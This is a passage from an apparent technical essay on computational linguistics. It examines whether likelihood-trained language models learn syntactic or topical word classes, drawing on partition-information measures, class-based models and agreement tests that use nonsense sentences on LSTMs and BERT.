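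With three classes, maximum likelihood again rejects the topics. The best partition puts *cats* with *mathematicians* and *doctors*, *rats* with *theorems* and *wounds*, and the four verbs in their own class. This resembles a division into subjects, verbs and objects, although swapping *cats* and *rats* gives the same score. The partition isn't syntactic, since only an animal sentence has the template Object Verb Subject, and a model with these classes gives *wounds eat theorems* a probability of zero. Maximum likelihood therefore doesn't reach the generalisation that English speakers make.

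Splitting a class never lowers the score. I(P) is the average, over the sentences of L, of the logarithm of how much more probable their templates are in L than in U(L). This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and merging outcomes can't increase it. An unrestricted search therefore ends with every word in its own class, where the model memorises the four sentences. Which classes maximum likelihood favours is an interesting question only if something limits the number of classes.

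The row with six classes shows what happens when there is room for both groupings. Its 5.755 bits are exactly the sum of 3 for the topics and 2.755 for Noun and Verb. This addition works for any pair of a contextual and a syntactic partition. Their template entropies add because the partitions are independent. Their word-level entropies add too, because a contextual partition has the same class frequencies in every position. A model with enough classes can therefore gain from both at once. (Another six-class partition, which puts the animal words in one set of positional classes and the remaining words in another, does even better, with 6.255 bits.)

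### When topics win

For a more general comparison, suppose that both kinds of partition have K equally frequent classes and that every sentence stays within one topic. The class of an independent word then carries log₂ K bits of information under either partition.

- Topics: the only uncertainty in a sentence is its topic, which costs log₂ K bits. The information is n log₂ K − log₂ K, or (n − 1) log₂ K. In effect, the first word reveals the topic and the other n − 1 words come free.
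- Syntactic classes: the uncertainty is the template. If T is the entropy of the templates, the information is n log₂ K − T.

The topics therefore have the higher likelihood when T is greater than log₂ K. With eight topics and eight parts of speech, for example, log₂ K is 3 bits, and T exceeds this when the language has more than eight equally common templates. English sentence patterns vary much more than that, and T grows with sentence length while log₂ K stays the same.

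If the classes differ in frequency, the condition uses the entropy H of a single class under each partition, and maximum likelihood prefers the topics when (n − 1)H(topic) is greater than nH(syntactic) − T. In the four-sentence corpus it prefers them to Noun and Verb even though T is zero, because the entropy is 1.5 bits per word for the topics and 0.918 for Noun and Verb.

### What real sentences are like

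The first assumption to check against real text is that T is large. Lyon and Brown, in *Evaluating Parsing Schemes with Entropy Indicators*, measured sequences of part-of-speech tags in 351 sentences from engine maintenance manuals, which averaged 18 words, counting punctuation marks. A tag had an entropy of 3.96 bits on its own, 2.66 bits given the tag before it and 2.13 bits given the two tags before it. *Using Single Layer Networks for Discrete, Sequential Data* reports the same kind of decline in a million words of hand-tagged English.

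Adding these figures along an 18-word sentence (3.96 + 2.66 + 16 × 2.13) gives a template entropy of about 41 bits. The tag set had 28 members, excluding four markers that the researchers added for another purpose, and log₂ 28 is 4.8 bits. The estimate is rough because Lyon and Brown attach no significance to the absolute values, the sample is small, and looking back only two tags misses longer dependencies. Even so, T is about eight times log₂ K, so if the other assumptions held, maximum likelihood would prefer topics by a wide margin.

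The other assumptions don't hold. Words such as *the*, *of* and *is* occur in sentences on every topic, so they can't belong to any one topic class. If only m of the n words in a sentence are specific to a topic, and the shared words have their own class, the topics add only (m − 1) log₂ K bits to what the pattern of shared words already provides. A three-word sequence with one topical word gains nothing from the topics, because there is no other topical word to predict.

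Bailly and Gábor's figures suggest how much this matters. They measured topic information in three-word sequences from Simple English Wikipedia articles on three topics, assigning each word to the topics in proportion to how often it occurred in each, and got 0.061. If every word had belonged to just one of three equally common topics, the figure would have been 2 log₂ 3, or 3.17 bits. The measured figure is about 2% of that (or 3%, if they used natural logarithms). It may understate the gain in likelihood, because I(P) is only a lower bound when words are split between classes. Three words also give little evidence of the topic, and a whole sentence would give more.

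Topical words also appear outside their topics, as when a report about a hurricane mentions doctors, so knowing a sentence's topic leaves some uncertainty about the class of each word. For long sentences, topic classes then give the higher likelihood if knowing the topic reduces the uncertainty about each word's class by more than the preceding tags reduce the uncertainty about the next tag. In the engine manuals, the preceding tags reduce it by 3.96 − 2.13 = 1.83 bits per word. To match this, knowing the topic would have to cut the effective number of candidate classes by a factor of about 3.5 for the average word, including words like *the* and *of*. That seems unlikely for ordinary prose with a small number of classes, though this is an inference from a small technical corpus.

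Order also carries more information in long sentences than in short ones. Eighteen different words can be arranged in 18! orders, and log₂ 18! is about 52 bits. When every word has its own class, the information from order is this figure minus the uncertainty about the order that remains once the words are known. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often the words determine the order by scrambling sentences and searching for the order to which GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, assigned the highest probability. The search repeatedly cut the current string into pieces, rearranged them and kept any arrangement that raised the probability.

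On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, reconstructions by the smallest standard GPT-2 model scored 50 out of 100 for overlap with the originals, and those by a larger one scored about 55. The small model assigned its own reconstructions slightly higher probability than the originals, with an average surprisal of 5.19 per word against 5.22 (in natural-log units). The remaining mismatch is therefore partly due to the model's limits and partly a sign that some sentences have more than one good order.

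Whitammer and colleagues conclude that order rarely adds much meaning to the words of an English sentence. The same result makes order more valuable in terms of I(P). If the words largely determine their order, a model trained by maximum likelihood can save most of those 52 bits by learning English order. A small set of word classes may not be enough to capture this predictability, since much of the order may depend on particular words.

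### Word classes chosen by likelihood

Brown and colleagues used likelihood to choose word classes in 1992, on a scale far beyond four sentences. Their basic model looks only at adjacent words. It predicts the class of the next word from the class of the current one, and then the next word from its class:

p(next word | current word) = p(next class | current class) × p(next word | next class)

Classes make the model much smaller. The vocabulary had 260,741 words, so a model of word pairs would need about 68 billion adjustable probabilities. With 1,000 classes, it needs about 1.26 million.

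They showed that for a long text the highest average log-likelihood per word is the mutual information between adjacent classes minus the entropy of a single word. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one class reduces uncertainty about the other. For two-word sequences, I(P) equals this mutual information, since it is 2H(C) minus the entropy of class pairs. Their result is therefore the two-word version of the formula above, with one H(W) instead of two because the model takes the first word as given.

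Brown and colleagues knew of no practical way to find the best partition, so they used a greedy algorithm:

1. Put every word in its own class.
2. Merge the two classes whose merger loses the least mutual information.
3. Repeat until the desired number of classes remains.
4. Go through the vocabulary, moving each word to whichever class gives the highest mutual information, until no single move helps.

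Even with careful bookkeeping, this became impractical beyond about 5,000 words. For the full vocabulary, they started with the 1,000 most frequent words in separate classes, then added the remaining words one at a time in order of frequency, merging two classes after each addition.

From 366 million words of text, this method produced some classes that a grammarian would recognise and others that look more like topics. One class contains days of the week, another months, and others family members, units of measurement and first names. One consists of *that* and two misspellings, *tha* and *theat*. A class from a random sample includes *court*, *judge*, *jury* and *magistrate*, and another includes *industry*, *producers*, *makers*, *fishery* and *addiction*.

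The four-sentence corpus shows on a small scale why such mixtures arise. It contains eight pairs of adjacent words, such as *cats eat* and *eat rats*. With two classes, Noun and Verb give 1 bit of mutual information between neighbours, and so does the split between animal words and the rest. With three classes, the topics give 1.5 bits, while the subject-like and object-like partition, which was best for whole sentences, gives only 1. The highest possible figure is 1.561 bits, and this partition reaches it:

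- *cats*, *rats*, *mathematicians*, *theorems*
- *eat*, *fear*, *prove*
- *doctors*, *heal*, *wounds*

The first two classes are nouns and verbs, and the third is a topic. Any distinction that helps to predict a neighbouring word raises the likelihood, whether it is syntactic or topical, so the best partition may combine both kinds.

The number of classes also affects the mixture in real text. McMahon and Smith (1995), in *Improving Statistical Language Model Performance with Automatically Generated Word Hierarchies*, used the same criterion but worked from the top down, dividing the vocabulary into two classes, then each class into two, and so on. On the 569 most frequent words of a corpus of British English, the first five levels mostly separated parts of speech such as prepositions, pronouns, verbs, nouns and determiners (*the*, *this*). Differences of meaning became clearer at finer levels,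 for instance among the nouns. This fits the result for two classes in the four-sentence corpus. However, the experiment favoured syntax, because a model that looks only at neighbouring words can hardly detect a topic that links words at opposite ends of a sentence.

Grouping words into classes discards information that matters for prediction. Brown and colleagues tested models that predict each word from the two before it, using a separate million-word collection of varied English. The class-based model had a perplexity of 271, against 244 for a model that treated every word separately, but took about a third as much storage. Combining the two models lowered the perplexity to 236.

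### A class model and Chomsky's nonsense sentence

Pereira backed up his reply to Chomsky in 2000 by trying a similar model on *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* and its reversal. A model that simply copied the relative frequencies of its training text would, as he noted, give both strings zero. His own model predicts each word from the one before it by way of a hidden class, a variable that never appears in the text:

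p(next word | current word) = Σ p(next word | c) × p(c | current word)

The sum runs over the possible classes c. A word can lead to several classes with different probabilities, so nobody has to assign it to one in advance. Pereira allowed 16 classes and trained the model on newspaper text with an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden classes and adjusting the probabilities to raise the likelihood.

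The trained model gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of its reversal, a difference of nearly 18 bits. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Sprouse and colleagues (2018) report a ratio of only about 38, or a little over 5 bits, based on the probabilities of three-word sequences. In both cases, the more probable sentence is the one speakers judge more acceptable.

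Both strings contain the same five words, so a purely contextual model would give them equal probabilities. The preference must come from order, and Pereira's model learned it by maximising likelihood. The model's form directs it towards order, because with 16 classes and a memory of one word it can't memorise sentences or track topics across a paragraph. Pereira noted that models of this kind miss the link between *stocks* in one part of a paragraph and *bonds* in another, which a model that ignores order could pick up. But a single pair of sentences is a narrow test, and we can't tell from the ratio whether the 16 classes resemble parts of speech.

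### Do neural language models lean on context?

Bailly and Gábor suggest that neural language models tend towards shallow contextual generalisations, probably because they are trained by maximum likelihood. They do not demonstrate this, since their own experiments measure information in partitions without training any neural model. Their evidence about neural models comes from other researchers' work, including findings that networks rely on surface cues. They also argue that a learner can acquire syntactic generalisations from a corpus, but not by maximising likelihood. In the four-sentence corpus, maximising likelihood does lead to Noun and Verb when there are two classes, so the example supports a weaker claim, that maximising likelihood does not reliably lead to syntactic classes.

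The calculation with K classes also applies only to models that must sort words into a limited number of classes. A neural language model represents each word in its context as a long list of numbers, and different parts or combinations of these numbers can record the word's topic and its grammatical role. Such a model can gain from both, as the six-class partition does.

Experiments on trained networks support the same conclusion. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measured how much earlier text helps transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next word. Shuffling all the words in the earlier text removed 41% of the usable information when that text was at a middle distance from the predicted word, and 84% when it was far away. Shuffling the order of three-word blocks, which keeps neighbours together, removed 31%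 and 50%. The models therefore drew on both word order and which words occurred close together, even at long range.

A network trained on shuffled text can also contain information about word order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* describes tests of networks trained on normal and on shuffled text, using probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read information from a network's internal activations. One probe predicted which of two words came first in a sentence, and another predicted a word's position. Given 2,000 or more examples, the probes recovered positions almost perfectly from both kinds of network. But networks of this type receive each word's position as part of their input, so the result doesn't show that they had learned anything as abstract as Noun or Verb.

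## Finding syntactic classes in a corpus without labels

Maximum likelihood rewards a bit of information about which words occur together as much as a bit about word order, so finding syntactic classes requires a different objective. The strict definitions of contextual and syntactic partitions can't serve as that objective. The fifth sentence that Bailly and Gábor add to their corpus, *doctors heal fear*, is enough to put all ten words into a single class, and ordinary text has many words that connect topics as *fear* does. Two unrelated classifications will also overlap slightly by chance in a finite sample, so a test that requires an overlap of exactly zero will reject almost everything.

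Bailly and Gábor therefore replace the two yes-or-no tests with two quantities to minimise, each with a tolerance that the researcher sets.

### The two tolerances

The tolerance γ (gamma) applies to contextual partitions. The information in a partition, I(P), is the sum of a company part and an order part. A partition is γ-contextual if no other partition has a lower value of

(order part of P) − γ × I(P)

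Order information raises this quantity, and total information lowers it at a rate set by γ. If γ is zero, putting all words in one class does as well as any contextual partition, since both score zero. If γ is one, only company information counts, and the best partition gives every word its own class. Useful values lie in between, where a partition is allowed a little order information if it also captures a lot of company information.

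The tolerance μ (mu) applies to syntactic partitions. Let P* be a γ-contextual partition. The overlap I(P; P*) is the number of bits that a sentence's template under P reveals about its template under P*, and it is zero when the two are independent. A partition is syntactic in the relaxed sense if it minimises

I(P; P*) − μ × I(P)

(If there are several γ-contextual partitions, the largest overlap counts.) Now compare a partition P with a finer one, P′, that carries more information. The finer one does at least as well when

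I(P′; P*) − μ I(P′) ≤ I(P; P*) − μ I(P)

Moving the overlaps to one side and dividing by the added information gives the rule for accepting P′:

[I(P′; P*) − I(P; P*)] / [I(P′) − I(P)] ≤ μ

A finer partition adds information, and at most a fraction μ of it may overlap with context. At μ = 0.1, the partition may reveal at most one bit about the context for every ten bits it adds. By the same algebra, at most a fraction γ of the added information may come from order. The two tolerances interact because a low γ can merge topics that should be separate, and the syntactic classes can then absorb the differences between those topics without penalty.

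### The criteria on five sentences

Bailly and Gábor compare ten partitions of the five-sentence corpus. Animals, Science and Medicine no longer form a contextual partition, because *doctors heal fear* has the template Medicine Medicine Animals and no sentence has these classes in either of the other two orders. Merging the animal and medical words restores a purely contextual partition with 1.444 bits. Keeping them apart adds 1.152 bits, and 0.317 of these, a share of 0.275, come from order. Among the ten, the merged partition is best when γ is below 0.275, and the three-topic partition is best from there up to about 0.47. Above that, the best partition puts every word in its own class.

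For the syntactic criterion, Bailly and Gábor use the merged partition as P*.

| Partition | I(P), bits | Overlap with P*, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, Verb | 2.191 | 0.073 |
| Noun, Verb, *fear* on its own | 2.644 | 0.171 |
| Every word separate | 7.399 | 0.722 |

Splitting a single class into Noun and Verb adds 0.033 bits of overlap per bit of information. Splitting those into separate words adds 0.125 per bit, and giving *fear* its own class adds 0.217. Noun and Verb is therefore the best of the ten for any μ between 0.033 and 0.125.

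The ten partitions are a small selection, however, and one that is not among them does better:

- *cats*, *mathematicians*, *doctors*
- *eat*, *prove*, *heal*
- *rats*, *theorems*, *wounds*, *fear*

These classes resemble Subject, Verb and Object. All five sentences except *rats fear cats* have the template Subject Verb Object. The overlap with P* is 0.073 bits, the same as for Noun and Verb, but the information is 3.975 bits. This partition therefore scores better than Noun and Verb for any value of μ. It also rules out *wounds eat theorems*, which the scheme is meant to admit.

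The problem arises because *fear* is given a single class, although it occurs once as a verb and once as a noun. If *fear* is classed as a verb, *doctors heal fear* is the exception. If it is classed as an object, *rats fear cats* is the exception, and nothing then forces *cats* and *rats* into the same class. One ambiguous word should matter less in a larger corpus, where many nouns occur on both sides of the verb. But the example shows that a full search might not return the candidate that scores best among a hand-picked few.

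### Three topics from Simple English Wikipedia

Bailly and Gábor's figure of 0.061 for topic information comes from a test on Simple English Wikipedia articles about numbers, democracy and hurricanes, with about 430 sentences per topic and 2,963 different words. They used trigrams, which are overlapping sequences of three words. Each word had one profile over topics and another over parts of speech, using parts of speech assigned by a tagging program.

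The values for the topic profiles were 0.06111 in the real trigrams and 0.06108 in the shuffled ones. The scales of the plots imply natural logarithms, so both values are about 0.09 bits. Order therefore accounts for only about 0.06% of the information in the topics, and the partition is almost purely contextual.

The main test used nouns, adjectives, verbs, adverbs and wh-words such as *who* and *which*. For each of the ten possible pairs, Bailly and Gábor merged the two classes and then split the result in three ways:

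- by syntax, back into the two original classes
- by topic, into three classes
- at random, into two classes

Every split adds information, so the syntactic splits have to be identified by the ratio of added overlap to added information, not by the amount of information added. With μ = 0.5, the criterion accepts all the syntactic splits and rejects all the topical and random ones. The paper plots the added information on a scale up to 0.30 and the ratios on a scale up to 4.0, but gives no values for individual pairs, so the margin on either side of 0.5 is hard to judge.

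A ratio above one means that a split adds more to the overlap with the topics than to I(P). This is possible because the overlap includes the information a word's class gives about that word's own topic, whereas I(P) measures only the information the words in a trigram give about one another. Topic splits are therefore easy to reject using trigrams, which seldom contain two topical words.

Longer sequences could be harder. In the idealised case of K equally common topics that never mix within a sentence of n words, the topics carry (n − 1) log K of information and their overlap with themselves is log K, so the ratio of overlap to information is 1/(n − 1). That is 0.5 for three words, right at the threshold, and about 0.06 for 18 words. Real topics are much less tidy, and the experiment did not vary the length, but there is no reason to expect μ = 0.5 to work for whole sentences. A μ of 0.5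 is also too high for the four-sentence corpus, where any value above 0.3 favours giving every word its own class over grouping words into Noun and Verb.

Bailly and Gábor also looked for a value of μ that separated the splits and tested it on the same ten pairs, so the result shows only that a suitable threshold exists for this corpus. More importantly, they supplied the topics and the parts of speech themselves. The experiment shows that the criterion, which uses no grammatical information, can identify a good class when someone proposes it, but leaves open whether a program that started from unlabelled words would propose those classes.

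### From recognising classes to searching for them

In 2020, Bailly and Gábor were working on a way to build the categories step by step. They also outlined a version of the criteria for a particular family of models. It replaces each entropy with the lowest surprisal any model in the family can reach on the sample, so the search would favour classes whose syntax that family can express. They tested neither idea in that paper.

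Bailly, Leblond and Gábor (2023), in *Syntax and Geometry of Information*, replaced γ and μ with a single objective called abstraction, which needs no contextual partition for comparison. It gives each partition two coordinates:

- structural information, which is the same quantity as the order part of I(P)
- contextual information, which is the entropy of the templates, H(π(L)), minus whatever the lengths of the sentences account for

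Each coordinate is divided by its value when every word has its own class. The ideal partition is at (1, 0), where the classes fully determine word order and a sentence's template carries no information except the sentence's length. A partition's abstraction is e^(−d), where d is its distance from that point.

On the four-sentence corpus, this objective selects Noun and Verb. These classes capture 61% of the order information and give every sentence the same template, so their distance from the ideal is d = 0.39. Every other partition with more than one class gives some sentence a different template, so its d is at least 0.41. But adding *doctors heal fear* makes the objective fail as before, because the partition that treats *fear* as an object has d = 0.32, while Noun and Verb have d = 0.50.

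The ideal is also strange for a natural language, because it allows only one template for each sentence length. English has many, and abstraction counts all this variation as context, whether it comes from topic or grammar. In practice, optimising the objective produces a compromise between the two coordinates.

Bailly and colleagues tested the abstraction objective on 430,000 sentences of Simple English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 6,044 words and 36 parts of speech. Because there are too many partitions of the vocabulary to try them all, they took one word at a time, left every other word in its correct class, and checked whether the objective would put that word in the right class. Abstraction did so for 74.9% of the words, compared with 58.6% for the mutual-information criterion of Brown and colleagues. Abstraction also beat three other models fitted by maximum likelihood with at most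 36 classes.

They attribute two thirds of the Brown criterion's successes to what they call implicit disentanglement. A limit on the number of classes forces a likelihood-based method to discard information, including some about context, as the two-class limit did on the small corpus.

This is closer to a search than the 2020 experiment, but every decision still starts with the other 6,043 words correctly placed. A learner without labels starts with no words correctly placed, and its early mistakes could cause later ones. Bailly and colleagues acknowledge that any search must rely on shortcuts that may miss the optimum. No one seems to have published a run of the original γ and μ search on real text, or of its model-based version.

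### One component for order and another for topic

An older approach avoids measuring overlap by building the separation into the model. In the combined model of Griffiths and colleagues, the component that tracks the preceding words is a hidden Markov model, which moves from one hidden word class to the next. The component that tracks the whole document is a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics. Together they generate a document in these steps:

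1. Draw the document's mixture of topics.
2. For each word, choose a class on the basis of the preceding class or classes.
3. If it is an ordinary class, choose a word from that class.
4. If it is the one class reserved for content words, choose a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic.

Fitting the model means inferring the likely classes and topics from the text. The key assumption is that grammar affects all words over short distances, while only content words depend on the document's subject over long distances. Fitting also identifies the content words, without a list of them.

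Griffiths and colleagues used 20 classes and 200 topics on two collections of English totalling about 13 million words. The classes included prepositions, pronouns and past-tense verbs. One topic contained *blood*, *heart*, *pressure* and *lungs*, and another *forest*, *trees*, *land* and *soil*. A topic model on its own produced topics filled with *the*, *of* and commas. The classes matched parts of speech better than those from the clustering method of Redington and colleagues on the 1,000 most frequent words.

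The combined model gave the text a higher probability than either component did alone. The topic model did better than the hidden Markov model on a corpus of 1.1 million words but worse on the full collection, so which kind of structure fits real text better by likelihood can depend on the corpus. The combined model was less accurate at sorting documents into 15 genres. After training on the smaller corpus, the topic model alone was right 51% of the time, while versions of the combined model scored between 41% and 45%. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the combined model had less information for classifying documents because it assigned only about a fifth of the words to topics.

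The model recovers function words well, but it is less informative about the content words that matter for *wounds eat theorems*. The nouns it assigns to topics all share a single content class, and a topical verb would go there too, so the order component could not distinguish *cats fear rats* from *cats rats fear*. *Syntactic Topic Models* (Boyd-Graber and Blei, 2010) relaxes this separation of syntax and topic. Its model chooses words that fit both the grammatical position and the theme of the document, which is closer to Bailly and Gábor's idea that every word has a class of each kind, but is harder to fit.

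### Starting from grammatical annotation

Other methods make the separation easier by supplying some grammar. Yatbaz, Cirik and colleagues (2016), in *Learning grammatical categories using paradigmatic representations*, trained a small neural network on words already labelled with one of ten classes. The network received a sample of the words that could plausibly replace each word, rather than the word's neighbours. In *what have I got here?*, for instance, the likely substitutes for *I* are *we* and *you*. After 10,000 examples from speech to six children, the network classified 78–81% of words correctly, depending on the child, against 60–64% for a network that received the neighbours. The comparison somewhat favours the substitutes, because a language model trained on another 6.8 million words of such speech had generated them. Substitutes also don't separate grammar from meaning. In *they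 fall out*, the top substitutes for *fall* are *come* and *go*, which are verbs but also words for motion.

Li and Eisner (2019), in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, set out to remove the meaning. They began with vectors from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context as a list of about a thousand numbers. Their method compresses each vector into a tag, T, that keeps what helps to predict the sentence's grammatical structure and loses the rest. If X is the original vectors and Y is the parse, a diagram of which word depends on which, it minimises

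−I(Y; T) + β × I(X; T)

Here I(·;·) is mutual information, and a larger β (beta) gives more compression. The form resembles the μ criterion, but Bailly and Gábor's objective needs an example of context to exclude, while the bottleneck needs linguists' existing parses as prediction targets.

Li and Eisner trained their compression method on parsed sentences in nine languages, without part-of-speech labels. With 64 tags available, the compressed tags retained 71% of the information in the standard parts of speech on average, and about 80% in Spanish and French. In English, gradually relaxing the compression first separated nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and then smaller groups such as possessive pronouns. A parser that used the compressed tags beat one that used the standard labels in six of the nine languages. In English, it found 74.2% of the labelled links between words, against 71.2%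 with the standard labels. The standard set has at most 17 labels, but Li and Eisner adjusted the compression to make the comparison fairer.

To check that the tags no longer carried word meaning, they tried to recover word stems from a continuous version of them. The tags for *player* and *buyer* should look alike because the words do the same grammatical job, so a classifier should fail to tell *play* from *buy*. With light compression, the classifier's error rate could be below 15%. With moderate compression, it rose to 66% for vectors from ELMo's first layer and 89% for those from its second. The tags could still distinguish transitive from intransitive English verbs with 87% accuracy, a finer distinction than the standard labels make.

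Compression can't add information about a sentence's structure, so any the tags retained was already in ELMo's vectors, alongside the meaning. This is evidence that a model trained to predict words records more than topics, but weaker evidence that it learned syntactic classes from context. ELMo's lowest layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, preserved 74.2% of the part-of-speech information in English after compression, against 76.1% and 71.0% for the two layers that use context. In the English data, a word's identity alone removes about 91% of the uncertainty about its part of speech.

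## Testing trained models with nonsense sentences and new words

A network such as ELMo, whose vectors hold both grammatical and topical information, might still rely mostly on one of the two when it predicts words. To find out, researchers test networks on sentences in which word order and co-occurrence patterns conflict, or on new words, which have no co-occurrence patterns because they were not in the training data.

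### Crossing word order with word company

The strings *cats fear rats*, *cats rats fear*, *wounds eat theorems* and *wounds theorems eat* form a two-by-two test that crosses grammatical or ungrammatical word order with familiar or unfamiliar word combinations. The table gives invented log-probabilities (base 2) for two imaginary models. Each value covers the whole string, including the end of the sentence, because *cats rats fear* could also begin a longer grammatical sentence, such as *cats rats fear are rare*.

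| String | Order | Company | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cats fear rats* | right | familiar | −24 | −24 |
| *cats rats fear* | wrong | familiar | −34 | −34 |
| *wounds eat theorems* | right | unfamiliar | −41 | −32 |
| *wounds theorems eat* | wrong | unfamiliar | −50 | −33 |

The two mixed strings, *wounds eat theorems* and *cats rats fear*, contain different words, so their probabilities depend on how common the words are and how often they occur together, as well as on syntax. This makes it unreliable to test a model's syntax only by checking whether it gives *wounds eat theorems* the higher probability. Model B passes this test by 2 bits and model A fails it by 7, but model A gives a low probability to both strings about wounds, whatever the order. A model with perfect command of English grammar could do the same, since people seldom write about wounds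 and theorems together.

Comparing strings made of the same words avoids this problem. When the company is familiar, both models favour the right order by 10 bits. When it is unfamiliar, model A still favours the right order by 9 bits, but model B does so by only 1. The sound measure is how much the preference shrinks:

[log p(*cats fear rats*) − log p(*cats rats fear*)] − [log p(*wounds eat theorems*) − log p(*wounds theorems eat*)]

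This is 1 bit for model A and 9 bits for model B. Anything that affects both orders of the same words equally, such as word frequency, cancels out. Model A has learned something about word order that carries over to new combinations, while most of what model B has learned is tied to words it has seen together. Ranking the two mixed strings leads to the wrong conclusion about both models.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives a more general condition, which is that probability can reveal grammaticality when two sentences share the same underlying message, however unlikely that message is. Existing tests don't always meet this condition. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) analyses persistent errors on a standard collection of English minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence should differ in one small respect. In some categories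 the verbs also differ, such as *buy* in the grammatical sentence and *listen to* in the ungrammatical one. In another category, the grammatical sentences have very strange meanings. A model can fail such items for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

The test needs a nonsense sentence, a sensible sentence, and the reversal of each. In slides on language models and linguistics, Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 gives *Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily* a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reversal about 2⁻⁹³, a difference of 3 bits. Without a sensible sentence and its reversal for comparison, we can't tell whether 3 bits is the model's usual preference for English order or a small remnant of it.

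Most published tests report accuracy instead of bits. They count how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, first on ordinary sentences and then on nonsense, and measure the shrinkage as a drop in accuracy. Accuracy is less sensitive than bits. Model B would score 100% on both halves of the table, even though its preference for the right order almost disappears on nonsense sentences.

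### Replacing the words of real sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for later work in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They tested whether LSTMs could choose the right singular or plural form of a word that must agree with an earlier one. An LSTM is a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, and LSTMs were a leading kind of language model before transformers.

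They took sentences from grammatically annotated collections in four languages, with at least three words between the two that had to agree. They made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word that had the same part of speech and grammatical features, such as number. Words like *the* and *for* stayed in place. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The network was right if it gave *finds* a higher probability than *find* after the preceding words.

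| Tested | Real sentences | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, nonsense (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| LSTM, English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 6.9 |
| LSTM, Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 13.9 |
| LSTM, Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 7.3 |
| Italian speakers | 119 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 6.1 |

The Italian speakers did the same task, choosing between the two forms, and their accuracy dropped by almost as much as the LSTM's. Since people also find the task harder when words appear in unfamiliar combinations, requiring no drop at all would be too strict a standard for syntactic knowledge.

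Memorised word sequences can't explain the LSTM's results on nonsense. A model based on counts of sequences of up to five words scored 52.8% on the Italian nonsense sentences, no better than always choosing the more common form (54.1%). Among 68 LSTMs per language with different settings, those with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate at agreement. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. Bailly and Gábor's suspicion of maximum likelihood might lead one to expect otherwise.

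The English figures are the least reliable because they come from only two constructions, and accuracy on these changed in opposite directions. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on real sentences to 68.7% on nonsense ones. When two verbs joined by a conjunction had to match, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the low score on real sentences to ambiguous cases such as *if you have any questions or need/needs*, where the second form could be a noun. Their nonsense replacements removed some of this ambiguity.

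Replacement can also break grammatical rules that it should preserve. *Stay* doesn't normally take an object, so *it stays the shuttle* is arguably ungrammatical as well as meaningless. Random replacement may also bring in rarer words, which newer methods avoid by rearranging the words already in the text. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles the content words in a batch of web text within narrow categories, such as plural nouns or past-tense verbs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reassigns verbs within a single sentence, giving each noun the verb that belonged to the next noun, so that a doctor patrols and a police officer cross-examines.

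### A distracting noun

Agreement is a weak test of sentence structure when the subject and verb are close together, as in *dog barks*, because co-occurrence alone can give the right form. The test is harder when a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, comes between them. In *the plate near the glasses breaks*, the verb has to agree with *plate* although *glasses* is closer. Gulordava and colleagues found that attractors lowered accuracy for both the LSTM and the Italian speakers, and lowered it more on nonsense sentences.

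Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, examined this more closely using BERT, a transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They tested nine sentence patterns, each with sentences written for an earlier study, sentences from the Wikipedia text BERT was trained on, and nonsense such as *the gift in the origins reflects*. Each set of 10,000 sentences had equal numbers of singulars and plurals, so guessing would score 50%.

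BERT did well on the written sentences in every pattern. On nonsense sentences, its accuracy fell only a little when no attractor came between subject and verb, but it fell close to 50% when one did. The only pattern without an attractor where accuracy fell further was *the boy knows the girls play*, in which *the girls* can look like the object of *knows*. Adding *that* after *knows* solved the problem.

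These results suggest that BERT uses more than one cue. If it had only matched the verb to the nearest noun, it would have scored near zero on nonsense with attractors, because the nearest noun always had the wrong number. Relying only on sentence structure would have given a score nearly as high as on sensible sentences. A score near 50% implies that the two cues roughly cancelled out, and that word meanings help BERT choose the correct verb form in ordinary sentences.

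Lasri and colleagues also replaced one word at a time in the Wikipedia sentences. In patterns with an attractor, replacing the verb or the words just before it hurt BERT's performance most, even when those words belonged to a different clause and were irrelevant to agreement. Replacing the subject had little effect. BERT also often did better on the Wikipedia sentences than on the written ones, which suggests that it had memorised some word patterns. Goldberg had earlier found that BERT did well on Gulordava's nonsense sentences, but did not separate the patterns in this way. Lasri and colleagues did not test people on their sentences, so we don't know how many of these errors people would also make.

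### Evidence from larger models

Attractors still cause agreement errors in some larger models. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models have difficulty with agreement in structures that are also hard for people, and suggests that the models may have learned specific patterns instead of one general rule.

Other work finds more general mechanisms. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models for the units that responded most to each of 67 English syntactic phenomena. Agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun (*this dog*, *these dogs*), and between a pronoun and the noun it refers back to all relied on overlapping sets of units. The pattern also held in Russian and Chinese, and the units causally supported the models' performance. The overlap makes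 it less likely that the models store agreement as separate facts about particular words, although shared units could also serve a shared shortcut.

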